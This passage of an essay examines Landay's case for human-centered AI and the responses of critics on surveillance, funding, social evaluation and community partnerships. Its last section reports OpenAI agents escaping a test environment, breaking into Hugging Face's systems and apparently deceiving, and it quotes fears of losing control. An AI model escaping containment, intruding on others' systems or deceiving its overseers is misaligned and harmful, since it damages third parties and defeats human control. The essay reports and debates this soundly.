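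The report also pitches human-centered AI to executives, saying it "offers a competitive advantage", but doesn't compare companies that practise it with companies that don't. It recommends that product, research, legal, risk, design and business staff share responsibility for the results. That list leaves out community members, whom Landay's lecture puts on the team from the start. The report instead asks companies to involve them in creating data and to engage "relevant stakeholders" through pilots, which gives community members less influence than a place on the team.

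### Who speaks for a community, and who decides?

Landay's method doesn't specify who may speak for a community. Ziems and colleagues concede that there is "no prescriptive formula" for choosing which indirect stakeholders to put first. They suggest considering who has little voice in design decisions, who is most likely to suffer harm, and who might benefit unexpectedly. These criteria help a team choose a group, but the team must still choose people from within that group, and those with time for a workshop may not be typical. Forlizzi's work on hotels and casinos had a partial solution, because a union like Unite Here can claim to speak for its members. Food vendors outside an office building may have no such organisation. Ziems and colleagues also warn that building trust with a community can take years, and few product schedules allow for that.

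Landay also doesn't say who decides when the levels conflict. At the 2022 conference, Forlizzi called for teams whose members have conflicting perspectives, and Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University said they would have to learn to work with "productive discomfort". Both were describing how teams should discuss their disagreements. Landay expects social scientists and ethicists to have influence as team members, but he doesn't give them or the community a vote or a veto. If cyclists object to a car that its passengers love, the company can still sell it after hearing their objections.

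The 2026 industry report comes closest to naming a decision-maker. Zhao and colleagues want someone inside the company to be responsible for a system for its whole life, including the decision to retire it when it "no longer serve[s] users well". That standard covers only users, so a chatbot that pleased them could stay in service even if it harmed everyone around them.

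## What do supporters and critics make of it?

Landay's argument has spread mostly through invited talks and interviews. He has given the lecture in Vienna, London and Abu Dhabi, and McKinsey and BCG have interviewed him about human-centered AI for an audience of executives. In January 2026, three years after he first gave the lecture, Forbes quoted him in *AI For Good: What Does It Mean Today?* According to Stanford HAI, he told the magazine that "we need to move beyond just thinking about the user" and consider the broader communities that AI affects, which is the lecture's main point.

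Reporters usually ask Landay about other topics. Stanford HAI's page about him lists eight press mentions between July 2024 and September 2026, and its summaries connect only the Forbes piece with "AI for good". In the others he comments on topics such as jobs, medical chatbots, web browsers and a California safety bill. The coverage shows that Landay is a well-known AI expert, but not that this argument is well known.

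Landay has made his case mainly in slides and interviews, which gives academics less to cite. One article that cites it, *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024), lists his three levels beside several rival definitions of human-centered AI. Many of his audiences have come from HCI, the field that needs the least persuading. The teams known to follow his method are mostly his own students and co-authors, so it is too early to call the argument widely influential.

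### Alkhatib's reply to the 2019 essay

Ali Alkhatib, a doctoral student in Landay's research group, published a detailed criticism almost four years before Landay first gave the lecture. Alkhatib studied algorithms that make important decisions about people. His reply, published the week after Stanford HAI's launch, began as an objection to the essay on smart interfaces and grew into a case against the institute.

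Alkhatib first asked readers to imagine that their employer controls the office that senses a tired occupant and adjusts the light and sound. The employer could tune the blue light to get every bit of energy out of the staff and send them home exhausted. Software might track their eye movements and score them for "narcissism" or "psychopathy", and those scores would decide their careers. He thought such an office would appeal to someone who had never worked under constant monitoring, but would look threatening to a delivery driver who has to urinate in a bottle to keep up, or to a domestic worker who doesn't know whether the next house is safe. He mentioned teachers in West Virginia who had resisted this kind of measurement, but admitted that collective resistance is very hard to organise.

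Everything in this office works exactly as the employer wants, so Landay's later complaint about failed and misdirected projects doesn't cover it.

Alkhatib then turned to history. Landay had praised Engelbart's 1968 demonstration without mentioning that the Defense Department funded the Stanford Research Institute. Alkhatib compared computer scientists with the anthropologists who wrote classified studies of Japanese and other cultures for the American war effort in the 1940s. Anthropologists broadly agreed that this work was right because the enemy was Nazism. But the experience left them confident that they could use their knowledge for good, and some went on helping the government through the coups and proxy wars of the Cold War. The profession took more than a decade to recognise that this later work was different from helping to fight Nazism. Alkhatib feared that computer scientists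 were making the same mistake, this time mainly by working with companies.

The analogy is loose because designing an office is very different from planning a coup, but it explains how people with good intentions can end up serving whoever pays them. Landay's account of failed projects leaves this out.

Alkhatib's most basic objection was that a human-centered AI institute is a contradiction. Human-centered design starts with people and uses whatever solution suits their problem. He argued that an institute that starts with AI is "AI-centered" and will always find reasons for more AI. He also objected that the board had no members accountable to the public, that white men with no experience of being harmed by such systems dominated the leadership, and that the opening event's guests included Henry Kissinger and Condoleezza Rice.

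He wanted the institute to reconsider any leader with a stake in the spread of AI, and to refuse or return money from organisations that depend on AI's expansion. If people from marginalised groups had turned down invitations to take part, he wanted its leaders to ask them why. Without such changes, he wrote, the institute's success would be the worst outcome, because it would absorb money and influence that truly human-centered projects needed.

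### How far Landay has met these points

Landay's lecture partly answers the objection about surveillance by considering couriers and others whom a building's privacy protections miss. But Alkhatib was worried about ordinary employees at their desks, whose right to decline may mean little if their boss would like everyone to take part. Landay has included more groups but says little about power within each one, and he still counts residents and management together as users.

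The two now largely agree on method. Landay isn't starting from AI when he asks whether a city would do better with public transport than with self-driving cars, but the institute still starts from AI. A research team there could conclude that buses are better, but it would have to look elsewhere for the money to run them. In the two projects that Landay and his co-authors describe most fully, the sensing building and the fitness coach, the researchers began by studying people and still turned to AI.

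A design method cannot resolve Alkhatib's points about funding and leadership, because it guides a project team's choice of whom to consult, not an institute's choice of whose money to accept. Landay is comfortable with close ties to companies. At Davos in January 2026, he told BCG that the relationship is "really a two-way" one, in which the institute helps companies learn responsible, human-centered AI and the companies' problems keep its research grounded. He has a point, because researchers who never see how companies use AI will probably misjudge what goes wrong. But this arrangement also gives companies the influence Alkhatib warned about, because they help decide which problems count as real.

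Landay does want universities to keep a role of their own. In October 2025 he, Etchemendy, Li and Manning published *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good*, which, according to Stanford HAI, calls on academia to carry on open science as corporate laboratories become less open. That December, he and colleagues asked the federal government to support "team science" at universities. Neither proposal would have satisfied Alkhatib, because he objected to conflicts of interest rather than secrecy, and his historical example involved researchers who took government money.

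There is no evidence that the reply caused Landay to change his approach. His earlier slides credit *Value Sensitive Design* and *Design Justice*, and either book could have led him to look beyond the user.

### Individuals and groups

Wang, a sociologist at McGill University, and two colleagues think human-centered AI is narrower in practice than in Landay's definition. They examined how OpenAI evaluated the early models behind ChatGPT. The company judged GPT-3.5 by whether it followed a user's instructions, gave truthful answers and avoided toxic or biased ones. After releasing ChatGPT, it asked users to rate individual replies with a thumbs up or down. These evaluations all concern a single person's use of the model. Wang and colleagues argue that companies assume society will be fine if they look after individuals.

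The GPT-4 example complicates Landay's case for multidisciplinary teams. Before releasing the model, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test it for six months. They came from fields including law, education, healthcare, economics and HCI, which is close to the mix Landay wants. Yet in OpenAI's report on the model's risks, Wang and colleagues found far more about improving performance for individual users than about effects on society. Landay could reply that these experts were looking for faults in an existing model, whereas he wants them involved from the start. Still, recruiting people from many fields did not by itself broaden the evaluation, and a company could follow his staffing advice and get the same result.

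Wang and colleagues want evaluators to study groups and institutions, and how AI changes the way people deal with one another. Their examples come from upheavals in law, education and work in spring 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch. In a college, they would ask which students know how to use a chatbot for homework and which are likely to get caught. A developer couldn't learn either from checking every answer the chatbot gives, because the unfairness arises between the students and the college.

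They also offer existing procedures, which Landay's society level lacks. Assessors of health, environmental and human rights impacts already have to identify and predict a project's effects on a population, monitor the results and respond to them, and they can begin before the project does. Wang and colleagues would add ethnography (long observation of people in their own surroundings), participatory methods and large statistical studies.

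They warn against adding up the good and bad effects into a single verdict, since one group may gain from what hurts another. By that reasoning, a forecast that driverless cars would cut a region's traffic delays by a third is incomplete until someone works out whose journeys get shorter. They also note that some effects may emerge only when a very large number of people use a system. Even well-run early consultation cannot catch those effects.

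Landay would probably accept most of this, since his community and society levels cover much of what Wang and colleagues call "social-centered". They differ mainly on whether to restore the old term's broader meaning or add a new term. There is a case for a new one, because even Stanford HAI slips back into the narrow meaning. In its summary of the July 2026 industry report that Landay co-wrote, HAI complains that current measures don't show whether models benefit "the people who use them", a phrase that leaves out everyone else the models affect.

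### Should anyone still say "AI for good"?

In *AI for Good*, an interview published before the February 2026 AI summit in India, Abeba Birhane (2026) says she would abandon the term "AI for good" entirely. Birhane leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Her main reason is that hunger, violence against women and lack of schooling are political problems. Ending them takes political will, negotiation and changes to existing systems, which no software can provide.

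She also objects to the tools and their makers. Developers train AI on data that encode inequality and stereotypes, so she compares using it for social good to "building a palace with rotting wood". She accuses companies such as Microsoft and Google of promoting their good works while they power wars, deepen inequality and harm the environment. She thinks the "AI for good" label gives them an answer to critics. It frightens her that some African governments accept the promise that AI will let the continent "leapfrog" into prosperity and give little thought to how it might affect freedom of speech or movement.

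Landay would keep the aim of these projects but change who works on them. Birhane's argument implies that even a good team may build something that can't fix the problem. For example, women in a town could help design an app for reporting violence, and the police could keep ignoring the reports. But many projects have smaller aims. The eye-screening tool in Thailand, which reads photographs, can be useful even though the country still has too few specialists. Birhane's objection is much stronger against a summit speech about ending hunger than against a project with such a limited aim.

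Birhane also wants governments to demand sound evidence of benefit before they adopt AI. This is a good standard, and a few projects now have such evidence, including Google's trial of its tutor in Sierra Leone. She could fairly answer that higher maths scores are the kind of "surface-level" improvement she expects, while the damage to society takes longer to appear. That may be true, but it would be hard to test, and governments would still have no clear way to decide today.

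She would rather support small, community-driven organisations, and says many of them do excellent work without calling it AI for social good. She doesn't name any or give results, so she hasn't shown that they meet the standard she sets for large companies. If she is right, though, anyone who counts only projects with that label will miss some of the best ones.

The journalist Josh Tyrangiel defends "AI for good" projects in a 2026 book by giving examples of ones that worked. The examples are good evidence that AI can help with social problems, but weaker evidence against Landay, who says only that these projects often go wrong. Testing his argument would require knowing how the successful teams worked, especially whether they involved the people affected before settling on a solution.

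### What partnership costs community organisations

Many "AI for good" teams do have a partner outside computer science. In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) asked those partners what they gained from the collaboration. They held 16 interviews with people who worked, or had worked, for charities, international organisations and government services. The interviews covered 14 projects in fields such as humanitarian aid, agriculture, health and misinformation. The technical partners came from universities, fellowship programmes and companies.

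Only two of the 14 projects had reached deployment, although many interviewees had expected a working product. The sample is small and some projects were still running, so this is not a failure rate. But all 14 involved a community organisation, so having such a partner is not enough to get a tool into use.

The interviewees' organisations contributed ideas and a great deal of labour, but their goals often gave way to those of funders and the technical team. Lin and colleagues explain that the technical team might not mind because researchers can gain access to data, a new computational problem and the chance to claim possible real-world impact in a publication, even from a project that nobody ever uses. Landay mostly blames failure on builders who don't understand the problem, but these interviews suggest that projects may also fail because builders who understand their partner's problem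 well enough still have reasons to work on a different one.

The organisations' staff still believed in the projects' potential and saw value even in the reduced results. Those results may have been useful, but staff may also have been reluctant to sound disappointed because their organisations depend on grants and outside technical expertise. Interviews alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

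Lin and colleagues review earlier research that describes further problems. AI developers often consult people briefly without giving them a part in decisions, and treat a client organisation as a stand-in for the people who will use the system. They blame frontline workers for poor data and undervalue what those workers know. Community organisations are also imperfect representatives, because their staff may have reasons to put their own managers' or the developers' values ahead of the community's.

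The interviewees wanted the technical team to build a relationship with them before choosing a project. They also wanted to co-lead the project throughout, and they asked for investment in the technical skills of the people who would use the result. Lin and colleagues add that the organisations should get proper pay for their expertise. Landay agrees about starting early, but joint leadership goes further than the place on the team that he offers community members. A co-leader can insist that the project stay on the original problem, while a team member might only be able to object.

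Lin and colleagues recorded what these organisations wanted but did not test whether jointly led projects do better. The fitness coach trial doesn't answer that question either, because no community partner was in charge. Paying partners and taking time to win their trust would make each project slower and more expensive. That could still be good value if more than two in 14 projects then reached the people they were meant for, but finding out would require comparing jointly led projects with others.

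### Catastrophic risk

A different fear about AI was in the news in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects humans to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better ways to align it, and says most people could then die. A week later, the San Francisco Examiner covered Landay's response in *Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism*. According to Telecomlive's *Real AI threats are disinformation, bias, and lack of transparency*, he had said in an earlier Economic Times interview that he was not worried about superhuman intelligence and cared more about harms that people already suffer.

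Some of his colleagues sound more alarmed. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, from the same month, reports on a panel about an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diyi Yang, who co-wrote the July industry report with Landay, said hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period. The political scientist Rob Reich was most troubled by what looked like deliberate deception, and saw "genuine cause for concern". Landay contrasts distant, speculative fears with present harm, but after such an incident, loss of control is no longer entirely speculative. The panel's remedies included greater transparency, so Landay and his colleagues agree on at least part of the response.

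Landay's argument about design offers little help with the technical side of this problem. A team can consult everyone affected and still build agents that deceive it, because knowing what people need doesn't enable the team to make a system do it. His method is more relevant to deciding whether to take the risk at all. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face even though it wasn't operating them, which puts it at his community level. An extinction risk would extend that level to everyone alive. Axios observes that researchers may calmly discuss a 10% chance of catastrophe, while hardly anyone would board a plane with those odds. If cyclists should have a say in the design of a self-driving car, then by the same reasoning the public should have a say in whether companies build superintelligence.
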